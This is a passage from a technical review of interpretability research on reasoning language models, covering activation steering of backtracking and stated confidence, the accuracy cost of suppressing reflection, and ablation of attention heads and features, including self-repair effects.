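| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, but its own results average about 8% for the four distilled pairs and reach 11% only when QwQ-32B is included. Either figure is far below 76%. The 76% is partly due to very small models with small gaps. The half-billion-parameter pair differs by only nine points on MATH500, and its hybrid recovers nearly all of that difference.

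Control experiments showed that both the choice of vectors and the timing of steering matter. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Random directions of equal length made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Steering at random positions removed all of the benefit in the smaller pair and well over half of it in the larger.

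The hybrid does not show that a base model can reason unaided, because the reasoning model marks every point where it would have written something different from the base model. These points are frequent enough to matter, although the program steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the recovery comes from backtracking or checking, because it measures only accuracy.

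The hybrid results can be reconciled with those of Ward and colleagues, who studied the pair in which the hybrid recovered almost nothing. Llama-3.1-8B may well represent that a sentence is the kind that precedes backtracking without having learned to respond to it, which would explain why steering the base model failed in both studies. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge the possibility that their training procedure found poor vectors for the distilled models.

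### Stated confidence and the decision to go on

Ward and colleagues did not establish what their direction represents. In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues started instead with the model's confidence in its answer, which ought to matter for backtracking, and tested whether the confidence direction steers backtracking.

The dataset contains about 9,400 traces from Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and an R1-Distill model, all with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Another language model marked the answer proposals, which are sentences that reach an answer and after which the reasoning model could plausibly stop. About 87% of the traces contain only one unique answer, so most of the roughly eight proposals per trace repeat an earlier one.

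At each proposal, they appended the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the expected digit from the model's probabilities for each digit. The confidence direction is the average activation at the end of this sentence for 100 high-confidence proposals minus the average for 100 low-confidence ones. For comparison, they built a commitment direction from the model's behaviour by subtracting the average activation for earlier proposals from the average for final ones.

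They then steered a single token with each direction, with edits up to the length of the average activation. The table shows the gap between the effects of positive and negative steering, first on the probability that a backtracking word comes next and then on the stated confidence.

| Model | Backtracking: confidence direction | Backtracking: commitment direction | Stated confidence: confidence direction | Stated confidence: commitment direction |
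|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

A direction derived from answers to a question about confidence controls backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which was derived from backtracking itself. But the commitment direction barely changes the model's stated confidence. The two directions are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.03 in the layers around the best layer for steering.

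We would expect this asymmetry if confidence feeds into the decision to backtrack and the commitment direction acts later, closer to the choice of words. The logit lens supports that reading. In Olmo 3, the negative end of the confidence direction favours words such as "questionable" and the positive end favours words such as "flawless". One end of the commitment direction favours "However" and "But", and the other favours the first character of the tag that closes the reasoning. The commitment direction works best at layer 43 in Olmo 3 and the confidence direction at layer 23, but both work best at layer 46 in the R1-Distill model, so the difference in depth isn't general.

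Cheng and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the confidence direction might only separate late passages from early ones, since confidence tends to rise over a trace. They rebuilt the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions, which removed 83% of the difference in position. The new direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. The second explanation was that the confidence question might just measure the probability that "Wait" comes next. A direction built from that probability steered backtracking better than either of the others, but like the commitment direction it had little effect on stated confidence.

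The study did not test a random direction. Ward and colleagues found that noise makes "wait" more frequent, so some of the increase in backtracking under negative steering could be a reaction to the disturbance itself. The decrease under positive steering is harder to explain this way, because noise has the opposite effect.

Other evidence connects uncertainty with reflection. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model divides its probability among many tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, steps just before a reflection had an average entropy of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for other steps. This difference is modest given the spread of about 0.35 in both groups, so many reflections must begin after steps that were not particularly uncertain.

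In unsteered traces, the confidence direction predicts backtracking better than Ward and colleagues' direction does. The more of it an activation contains, the lower the probability of a backtracking word, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.68 in the three models. It also correlates with whether the proposal is the last one in Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, but not at all in the R1-Distill model. Cheng and colleagues caution that models may use the direction less than steering does.

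### Confident activations against confident sentences

A model can also become more committed by reading its own confident words. Cheng and colleagues compared this effect with steering, using proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word. They appended either a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is" followed by the answer, or a neutral one, "So the answer is". In a third condition, they left the text unchanged and steered the last token of the original proposal at α = 1. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

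| Model | Reasoning ends within 128 tokens: neutral | Confident | Steered | Backtracking word next: neutral | Confident | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +6.2 | +15.9 | +10.5 | +6.3 | −2.7 | −47.9 |
| Qwen 3 | +18.2 | +27.3 | +15.6 | −3.4 | −13.9 | −70.3 |
| R1-Distill | +23.8 | +44.2 | +26.2 | −10.8 | −31.0 | −70.8 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering is more reliable than appending a sentence. This is true by a wide margin for the next word, but the appended sentence ended the reasoning more often in all three models. Steering in Qwen 3 lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 70 percentage points, but the share of continuations that ended soon afterwards rose by only 16 points. In most of the other continuations, the model must have carried on without a "Wait". The next-word probability used to compare directions therefore greatly overstates how often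 one edit makes a model stop.

In Qwen 3 and the R1-Distill model, the neutral sentence has more than half as much effect on ending the reasoning as the confident one. Much of the apparent effect of confident language may therefore come from restating the answer, which models tend to do shortly before they stop.

Steering was more effective than text edits in the opposite direction, keeping the model from stopping. Qwen 3 normally stops within 256 tokens at 98% of final proposals. Negative steering at α = −1 reduced that share by 28 percentage points, compared with 16 for replacing the proposal with a hedged sentence and 5 for appending one.

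### Steering for the rest of the trace

To change the behaviour for longer, Cheng and colleagues continued from each proposal and steered every new token, using weaker edits. They compared the results with newly sampled, unsteered continuations from the same point, which avoids the baseline problem in Troitskii and colleagues' mathematics test.

After proposals from the middle of a trace, positive steering shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average and removed 4.18 later proposals. Negative steering added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. Positive steering removed 6.2 proposals in Olmo 3 but only 2.0 in Qwen 3. Accuracy changed by 1.2 percentage points or less in every case.

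These figures are for the best strength in each model, which the researchers appear to have chosen from the same results. The usable range is narrow, and only moderate strengths provide evidence about backtracking. At α = −0.5, Qwen 3 wrote almost 20,000 extra tokens after mid-trace proposals, and its overall accuracy fell by 41 points. At α = +0.75, its continuations became longer instead of shorter.

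The outputs suggest that steering at moderate strength really changes what the model does next. In one competition problem, Olmo 3 originally proposed 107 and then began to question its assumptions. When it rewrote the proposal under positive steering, it affirmed 107, the correct answer, and stopped. Under negative steering, the R1-Distill model gave the right answer to a problem about lunch money, then reread the question and went back to the calculation.

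### Does less double-checking cost accuracy?

It usually does little harm, and results from Cheng and colleagues help explain why. A check is useful only if it corrects a wrong answer, and it does harm if it leads the model to abandon a right one. They looked at both cases among their 1,500 test proposals (500 per model).

In 186 of the cases, the proposed answer was wrong but the model had found the right one elsewhere in that trace or in another. Unsteered continuations recovered in 16.3% of attempts. Steering toward confidence lowered this to 13.0%, and steering away from it raised it to 18.3%. In another 163 cases, the proposed answer was right but the model had ended on a wrong one in a different trace. Unsteered continuations went wrong in 8.9% of attempts. Steering toward confidence lowered this to 6.9%, and steering away from it raised it to 11.2%.

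Weighting these by how common the cases are gives a loss of 0.124 × 3.3 ≈ 0.4 percentage points from missed rescues and a gain of 0.109 × 2.0 ≈ 0.2 from answers that the model no longer abandons, for a net loss of about 0.2 points. The differences come from a few dozen continuations, so the exact numbers are uncertain. By this calculation, accuracy should fall noticeably on problems where the first answer is often wrong and the model can correct it.

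When steering starts at the first token instead of after the first attempt at an answer, it can also disrupt that attempt. With α = 0.1 throughout, traces became 8% to 20% shorter. On AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems, Olmo 3's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. With four traces per problem, that is a difference of six traces, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. Olmo 3's average accuracy over all five benchmarks fell by 2.3 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 4.3, which is firmer evidence that steering made this model less accurate. In the other two models, the intervals for the average loss include zero.

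When the researchers waited 5,000 tokens before steering, Olmo 3 scored 79.2% on AIME and lost 0.7 points on average, but the savings fell by about half. They suggest that early overconfidence commits the model to a poor approach. However, some of the improvement is automatic because traces shorter than 5,000 tokens receive no steering.

Yan and colleagues steered reflection directly, and their strongest suppression gives a comparison across models. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems.

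| Model | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH500: tokens | MATH500: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | −48.5% | −1.75 points | −31.6% | −3.84 points |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | −43.2% | −0.08 points | −32.2% | −2.22 points |
| QwQ-32B | −32.4% | −0.14 points | −20.9% | −0.34 points |

The smallest model lost the most accuracy, only partly because steering shortened its traces more than those of the other models. At half the steering strength, its MATH500 traces shrank by 21.9%, about as much as those of QwQ-32B, and it still lost 1.5 points. On multiple-choice questions in accounting and computer science, it lost 6 to 8 points, while the two larger models changed by less than one point. Steering toward more reflection made traces on the two mathematics benchmarks 33% to 185% longer but never raised accuracy by a full point.

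The drop in accuracy may not come from losing checks. In the 8-billion-parameter model, reflection makes up 23.2% of the tokens on GSM8K, but steering removed 48.5%, so more than half of the removed tokens came from text that Yan and colleagues had not classified as reflection. Some of that text may be the later paragraphs of checks, which their keyword-based classification could miss. The rest would be ordinary reasoning, and losing it could lower accuracy even if every check were redundant.

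Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, tried to separate the two. They took the difference between reflective and other passages and removed the part that lies along the average activation of all the passages, as a stand-in for reasoning in general. With the remaining direction d, scaled to length 1, they applied

h′ = h − (1 − α)(h · d) d.

Here α = 1 means no edit, and the paper's standard setting of 0.7 removes 30% of the activation's component along d. In a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters, this setting reduced token use on MATH500 by 21.8% and accuracy by 0.1 points. A statistical test supported an accuracy difference of less than one point in either direction. Across three models and two benchmarks, token use fell by an average of 16.9%.

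The evidence is weaker beyond the problems used to develop the method. On 500 new mathematics problems, with the protocol fixed in advance, the saving was still 21.0%, but accuracy fell by 0.6 points and a loss of up to 1.7 points remained possible. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 1.5 points and the equivalence test failed.

When Hu and colleagues skipped the step that removes general reasoning from the steering direction, the reduction in output length on GPQA-Diamond rose from 20.9% to 43.4%, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%. They take this as a sign that the uncorrected direction suppresses useful reasoning. They may be right, but the larger cut in length could itself have lowered accuracy, and the drop amounts to only about seven of 198 questions. Comparing the two directions at equal reductions in length would be fairer.

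Any loss of accuracy from shortening traces should appear on harder problems. *VERS* (2026) tested several ways of shortening traces on 128 difficult competition problems, with eight attempts at each. Every method had lower estimated accuracy than the unsteered model at every model size. Some of the intervals include zero, but the results don't rule out a loss of more than two points for any method. On MATH500, the loss grew with difficulty. *VERS* notes that its tests cannot separate the loss of useful checks from other effects of steering.

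Yan and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They sorted the MATH500 problems by how often the 8-billion-parameter model solved them, and found that strong suppression lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on the easy problems, 6.8 on the medium ones and only 0.2 on the hard ones. But the model solved only 12.5% of the hard problems without suppression, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The comparison is also biased if the same ten attempts were used both to sort the problems and as the baseline. Problems that landed in the hard group partly through bad luck would improve on a second try, which would hide some of the damage. The unsteered models in *VERS* solved between 50% and 83% of their problems, so checks had more chances to correct an answer. The two sets of results are compatible if checks matter most on problems that a model can solve but often gets wrong at first.

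Models do not seem to reserve their checks for harder problems. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that reflective steps often make up a third or more of a trace, and that their share was highest on MATH500, even though the AIME problems in the same comparison are harder. Suppressing reflection everywhere therefore removes many checks that were unlikely to find an error.

A second look helps much more when the work certainly contains an error. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lee and Wu, 2025) gave two ordinary models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, worked solutions containing deliberate mistakes, each followed by a single cue. After cues such as "Wait" or "Check", the models reached the correct answer in 40% and 59% of cases, respectively. The rates were 30% and 34% after neutral symbols, and only 5% and 15% after cues such as "Answer",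 which make a model respond at once. The comparison with this last group overstates the value of reflection, because an immediate answer prevents any further work.

Chang and colleagues also averaged the activations at the cues and used the differences between the averages as directions. They used one of these directions to find a new cue, "Oops", after which the larger model was right 70% of the time. They then steered with the directions at one layer and only at the cue, and found it considerably easier to suppress reflection than to induce it. This is plausible for models this small, because any model can answer immediately, but finding the mistake takes an ability that adding a single vector may not provide.

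## Switching off features and attention heads

Ablation can test whether models rely on the same directions when nobody intervenes, which the steering experiments do not establish. If removing part of a model's activity makes a behaviour rarer, and equally large removals elsewhere leave the behaviour unchanged, the model was using the removed part on those inputs.

Many ablation studies remove attention heads instead of features. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. A head gives every earlier token a weight and gathers information mostly from the tokens with the largest weights. Researchers usually ablate a head by replacing its output with zeros.

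*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) both patched and ablated the same attention heads, using puzzles in which a model has to find a rule. Patching the heads' outputs changed the answers in predictable ways, which is evidence of sufficiency. There was also evidence of necessity, because ablating the highest-scoring heads one after another quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. In the control condition, the probability reached zero only after almost every head in the model had been removed.

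Long reasoning traces make it harder to choose a replacement for the output of a switched-off feature or head. Using an average output requires a set of reference texts, but traces differ in length, content and stage of reasoning. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), replacing head outputs with an average lowered performance from about 60 to about 50 both for heads linked to reasoning and for a comparison set from the base model, so the method barely distinguished the two groups. The study relied on setting outputs to zero instead, and described the result only as a test of how sensitive the model is to losing those heads.

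### Three heads that recognise a correct solution

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the base model Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers in an equation to reach a target. The trained model's checks are easy to find because it writes nearly the same kind of trace every time. Given 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it tries one combination after another and marks each failure with "(not 28)", until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20 and writes "(this works)". A single token, "this" or "not", marks each verdict.

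The prompt contains the target, so the model can check an attempt by comparing two numbers in its context. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that attend to the target when the model reaches a correct result. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave the target at least 10% of their attention.

They also worked backwards from the verdict. A simple classifier could predict from the activations just before the verdict whether the attempt was right, with over 90% accuracy at most layers. In each layer, they selected the 50 MLP neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the classifier's direction for a solved puzzle. Some of these vectors promote tokens such as "yes" and "correctly". The researchers then ranked the 33 heads by how strongly their weights would activate these "success" neurons, and switched heads off from the top of the ranking until the model no longer identified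 its solutions as correct. Switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough.

The test used 300 puzzles that the model had solved and marked as solved. With the three heads switched off at each verdict, the model rejected its own correct solution in nearly all cases and kept searching. The activations of most "success" neurons also fell to around zero or below, so the heads are upstream of them.

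The baselines were five random draws of 3 heads and five of 33. Random heads are a lenient comparison because most heads in the model attend only weakly to the target. A stricter baseline would have used other heads in layer 17, or three of the remaining 30 heads that attend to the target. But the effect is close to 100%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The edit may have just pushed the model toward "not" without removing the comparison. Most attempts in a trace are wrong, so "not" is the usual verdict, and a model that could no longer compare the numbers would probably write it by default too. Patching the three heads' outputs from a correct attempt into a wrong one would help separate the two explanations by showing whether the model then writes "this works". *The Validation Gap* (2025) reports a similar experiment in four small instruction-following models. Patching a few heads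 that respond to whether the digits of two results agree made the models better at detecting arithmetic errors.

Even so, the heads determine the result of a check, not whether the model checks. This model gives a verdict after every attempt, whereas a general reasoning model can move on without checking its answer. Lee and colleagues add that many tasks provide no target to compare an answer with, so the model has to check it against general knowledge, which may rely on other parts of the model.

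### A weak effect that depends on the measure

Zeroing the "success" neurons in layers 18 to 36 had a much weaker effect than removing the heads. The probability of "this" fell from 0.98, but "this" remained the most likely word. Lee and colleagues give the reduced probability as 0.70, 0.54 and 0.51 in three different places.

All three figures describe a large change. If "not" receives the rest of the probability, the log-odds of "this", ln [p / (1 − p)], where p is its probability, fall from 3.9 to 0.8, 0.2 or 0.04. On this scale, the neurons account for at least three quarters of the lead "this" has over "not". The verdict changes only when that lead is gone, so counting changed verdicts makes the neurons look unimportant.

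Also zeroing 50 "failure" neurons per layer made the model reject more correct solutions. Lee and colleagues attribute this unexpected result to the activation function, which in this model gives inactive neurons small negative values instead of zero. An inactive "failure" neuron therefore subtracts a little of its vector, which pushes the model slightly toward "success", and zeroing the neuron removes that push.

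Other rankings of the heads produced other sets that also stopped the model from recognising its solutions. The seven sets overlap heavily, so they are not strong evidence that many different groups of heads can support this recognition. Head 14 of layer 17 is in all of them, and heads 10 and 11 are in six each. A poor ranking takes longer to reach the heads that matter, so a set of 17 heads may contain many that contribute nothing. The overlap suggests that head 14 is the most important of the three, but it probably doesn't explain the effect alone, since the search went on to remove two more. Testing this by ablating each of the three heads separately and in pairs would take only six conditions.

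The result holds only partly for the base model, before reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues gave this model five worked examples and had it solve the same puzzles. Disabling the 33 heads still made it reject correct solutions in nearly every case, though it sometimes corrected itself afterwards. Disabling the set of three heads had this effect less often. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

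In the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, the edit had to be much broader, covering 351 of 1,920 heads, and the model still mostly recovered. It marked a correct solution as "not 62" and then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues take this as a hint of a larger verification circuit. But the same heads may simply have detected the mistake a few tokens later, because the paper describes switching them off only when a verdict is due, and they could work normally between verdicts. Keeping them off for the rest of the trace would distinguish between the two explanations.

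The results for this model depended heavily on the threshold for choosing heads. Requiring 10% of a head's attention instead of 5% selected too few heads, and the model then rejected a correct solution permanently in 0.4% of cases and temporarily in 25%. A 2.5% threshold selected so many heads that the model often abandoned the puzzle's format.

### Twenty-six features and a model steered off topic

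In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied restarts in Llama-3.3-70B, which has no special training in reasoning. They asked it everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and added the vector of an unrelated SAE feature at every token. The steering was strong enough to lower the average first-attempt score to about 30 out of 100.

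Sometimes the model recovered while the steering continued. In one example, it answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability reasonably well, apart from a stray reference to Snell's law from optics. A judge model split each response wherever the model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt. The model restarted in 7.4% of responses, and in 3.8% of all responses its last attempt scored higher than its first. The four smaller models in the study, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved after a restart in less than 1% of responses. The judge found no restarts in 7,892 responses generated without steering, so these restarts are a reaction to the intervention or to the text it produces.

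To find features that might be involved, McKenzie and colleagues shuffled unsteered answers so that each followed the wrong question. They selected 26 features whose activity differed between the correct and mismatched question-answer pairs, then zeroed them while steering the model as before. For comparison, they zeroed three random sets of 26 features, matched to the selected features by how often and how strongly they are active in unsteered text.

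| Prompts | Features zeroed | Responses | With a restart | Restart and better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 38 | None | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Original 38 | The 26 selected | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Original 38 | Random sets of 26 | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| 20 new ones | None | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 20 new ones | The 26 selected | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| 20 new ones | 18 of the 26, more active off topic | 239 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
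| 20 new ones | 8 of the 26, more active on topic | 240 | 4.6% | 2.9% |

On the original prompts, the drop of 1.9 percentage points would be almost four standard errors if the responses were independent. They share prompts and steering features, so the real uncertainty is larger, but the random sets slightly raised the rate. First attempts scored about the same in all conditions, so a large improvement in first answers does not explain the drop in restarts.

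The random features were matched to the 26 selected features on unsteered text, but the two sets may differ under steering. In responses that later restart, the 26 features are 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in responses without a restart. Zeroing them may therefore have been a larger edit than zeroing the random features. Matching the sets on steered, off-topic text would fix this.

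Results on the new prompts, which cover subjects such as biology and history, support the finding only weakly. Judging by the table, 23 responses contained a restart without ablation and 14 did with all 26 features zeroed, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. McKenzie and colleagues report that ablation lowered the rate of successful restarts by 30% to 45%, but by their figures, ablating the full set lowered it from 5.0% to 3.8%, a drop of 24%.

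The 26 features are also a mixed group. Fourteen were clearly more active in mismatched answers, while eight tended to be more active in on-topic ones. Their automatically generated labels range from hesitation in speech to document formatting and the end of a chat message. Removing the eight lowered the restart rate about as much as removing the other 18, although it should have had little effect if the features detected that the model had strayed from the topic. McKenzie and colleagues had not predicted this and suggest that the eight might play a gating role. Each ablation condition produced only 11 to 14 restarts, so it is too early to explain the pattern. The evidence supports only what the researchers claim, that the set contributes to explicit self-correction.

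Some of the features could simply help the model write phrases such as "Wait, that's not right". The judge counts only explicit restarts, so a model that returned to the topic without such a phrase would appear to have stopped correcting itself.

### What the text explains and what it leaves

McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether the words alone could cause the restarts. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses, presented them to the unsteered model as the beginning of its own answer, and let it continue. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the passage, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of responses to the same prompts, and about half of its restarts helped. (This rate is below 7.4% because the test needed long off-topic passages, which excluded prompts where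 the model had restarted early.)

Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, so the model does not need to detect that someone has altered its activations. The steering itself seems to make restarts less likely. The 26 features could still play a role by helping the model process the text it reads. Zeroing them while the unsteered model continues the off-topic passages would test this directly. If restarts again fell by about a quarter, the features would be part of the model's ordinary response to text that does not fit the question.

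The second control tests whether the model's recent on-topic words help keep it on the right subject after a restart. For 447 successful recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of text written under steering. Answers without any help scored 8.7 on average, continuations of a clean on-topic passage of matched length scored 30.4, and the model's own text after its restart scored 54.5. The clean passage accounts for 21.8 of the 45.8 points gained, or just under half.

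The remaining half probably overstates how much the words leave unexplained. The 447 cases include only successful recoveries, which raises their average, while the continuations of the clean passages are new samples that could turn out well or badly. A fairer test would cut each response just after the restart wording and sample several new continuations under the same steering.

The ablation gives no evidence that the features explain any of that remainder, though in principle they could. Removing them made restarts rarer but no less successful. Among responses with a restart, 51% improved both with and without the ablation. The evidence therefore links the features to the start of a restart, which off-topic text can already trigger, but not to the recovery that follows. The features may help turn a perceived mismatch into a restart, but three quarters of the restarts happen without them.

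### When removal breaks more than the behaviour

An ablation can suppress a behaviour by damaging the model so badly that little normal behaviour survives. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*. (They are not the group that steered stated confidence.) They compared the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill Qwen model in its normal mode, where it writes a reasoning trace, with a mode where they kept the trace empty. They trained an SAE on layer 13 for each mode and found that a few very strong features dominated the activations while the model reasoned.

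They then suppressed the three features with the highest total activity, one at a time and only while the model was writing its trace. The table gives rates as changes per 1,000 tokens.

| Measure | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "wait" and "maybe" | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| Mathematical formatting | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Final answers still in a box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
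| Length of output | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Variety of vocabulary | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Suppressing feature 4416 made words such as "wait" rarer, but this is very little evidence that the feature represents doubt, because the model's output also changed in other ways. The model stopped putting its final answer in a box in 90% of cases, wrote five times as much and repeated itself. If the experiment had counted only words such as "wait", 4416 would have looked like a feature for doubt, and its top activations seem to support that reading because they include phrases like "isn't working".

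Cheng, Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share features, and that the model compensates for the disruption by writing more. The features may be shared, but the text grew longer while its vocabulary shrank by more than a third, which looks more like looping than compensation. The same loops may have caused the missing boxed answers. The model normally writes the boxed answer after the trace, where the edit no longer applied, so it would not reach that point if it got stuck in the trace.

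Switching off the most active features is likely to cause this kind of damage. Feature 4416 had a strength of 73 to 75 on easy, medium and hard problems, so zeroing it removes a large and nearly constant part of the activation. The study describes no comparison with random features of similar activity. Few features would be as active as these three, but the next most active ones could serve as a first comparison. Lowering each feature to the weakest level it normally reaches, instead of zeroing it, would be a gentler edit.

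Removing heads causes similar problems. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), models without the selected heads kept writing text that resembled reasoning but never reached the phrase "The answer is". They also mixed people and quantities from the prompt's examples into the new problem. Removing random heads more often left the structure of the trace intact, so the selected heads have a specific role, though that role may be as broad as keeping track of which problem the model is solving.

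The damage also builds up over a trace. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that count items by listing them and, from a chosen point onward, ablated the heads that find the next item. Failures on the next item rose by 60 percentage points in a Qwen model and 80 in a Gemma model, compared with 10 and 6.7 for random heads from the same layers. Failures on the final count rose by 100 points in both models, but random heads also raised them by 36.7 and 56.7 points. The next item therefore separated the selected heads from the random ones much better than the final count did. This suggests that, for reasoning traces, measuring whether a check begins right after the ablation is better than counting all the checks in a trace.

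### How other parts of the model hide a removal

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other parts of the model make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

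Researchers measure compensation by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the component's own output adds to a word's score. The total effect is how much the score falls when they remove the component and let the later layers respond. If a head adds 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

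Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. Compensation occurred in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the score even rose after the removal. Part of the explanation has nothing to do with backup components. Before a model computes its word scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so everything that remains counts for more:

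change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect,

where S′ is the value after the removal. With an original score of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% rescaling hides almost 40% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation they measured. In one head they examined, replacing the output with zeros always shortened the stream, while replacing it with the head's output on other text did so for 91% of tokens.

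More recently, researchers have disagreed about whether the other parts react to the removal at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many of these parts were already opposing the signal before it was removed. For example, if one neuron adds 4 to the score of "true" and a later neuron always subtracts half of what the first adds, their net contribution is 2. Removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4, as though something had repaired half of the damage.

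They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements as true or false. Instead of only removing the main signal, they set it to several strengths λ, from its normal value (λ = 1) to the value it has for the opposite statement (λ = −1). In this range, the contribution of most later components followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own contribution + γλ.

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of those, which means these 52 work against the main signal even in the unedited model. A component that switched on only after a loss would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

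The same scale shows that zeroing a neuron can reverse and amplify its signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. The midpoint is 4, so λ is the neuron's value minus 4, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −4, four times the normal signal for "false". This could easily happen with features that are always strongly active, such as the three in the *Thinking vs. NoThinking* study.

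In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe compensation in the older terms, as dormant backups becoming active. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three heads contribute heavily to supplying the name. Removing them changed the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

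A small effect means different things under the two accounts. If a component always has an opponent, the small drop correctly measures what the pair contributes to the output, but if a backup takes over only after the removal, the drop understates what the removed heads normally contribute. Ahmad and colleagues found that the seven heads that follow their law in the GPT-2 example all oppose the signal in the unedited model, which favours the first account in that example. However, they studied single-word answers and leave open whether the law holds when a model writes longer text.

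When writing a reasoning trace, the model can also compensate by reading what it has already written. The 14-billion-parameter model that rejected a correct solution and then wrote "Wait" recovered in its next sentence, after any compensation within the first token had failed. An experiment that measures only the final answer would miss both the failure and the recovery.

### Reading a partial effect and a null effect

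The fall in the restart rate that McKenzie and colleagues found, from 7.4% to 5.5%, has several possible explanations. The features might be essential for a quarter of the restarts and irrelevant to the others. They might make every restart slightly more likely, so that switching them off removes only the borderline cases. Or the model might depend on them heavily, but later layers make up for most of the loss. Each explanation would produce the same average rate, so the result doesn't show that the features cause a quarter of restarts.

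An experimenter could distinguish the first two possibilities by measuring the probability of the restart phrase at the token where each restart began, with and without the features. A few large drops would suggest that some restarts need the features, while many small drops would suggest that the features contribute a little to every restart. To test for compensation, the experimenter can remove the features and hold later components at their original values. Gong and colleagues did this with the backup heads in GPT-2, and the correct name's lead fell sharply.

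A null effect is harder to interpret, because an ablation may show no effect for reasons that have little to do with the feature. For example, the measure may be unable to register a change. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a copying task, which GPT-2 small solved 99.5% of the time, with an arithmetic task on which it scored 0.0%. No ablation can lower a score of zero, so an unchanged arithmetic score would not show that the ablation was specific to copying. Similarly, counting verdicts hid most of the effect of Lee and colleagues' "success" neurons, so probabilities are a better measure than changed words.

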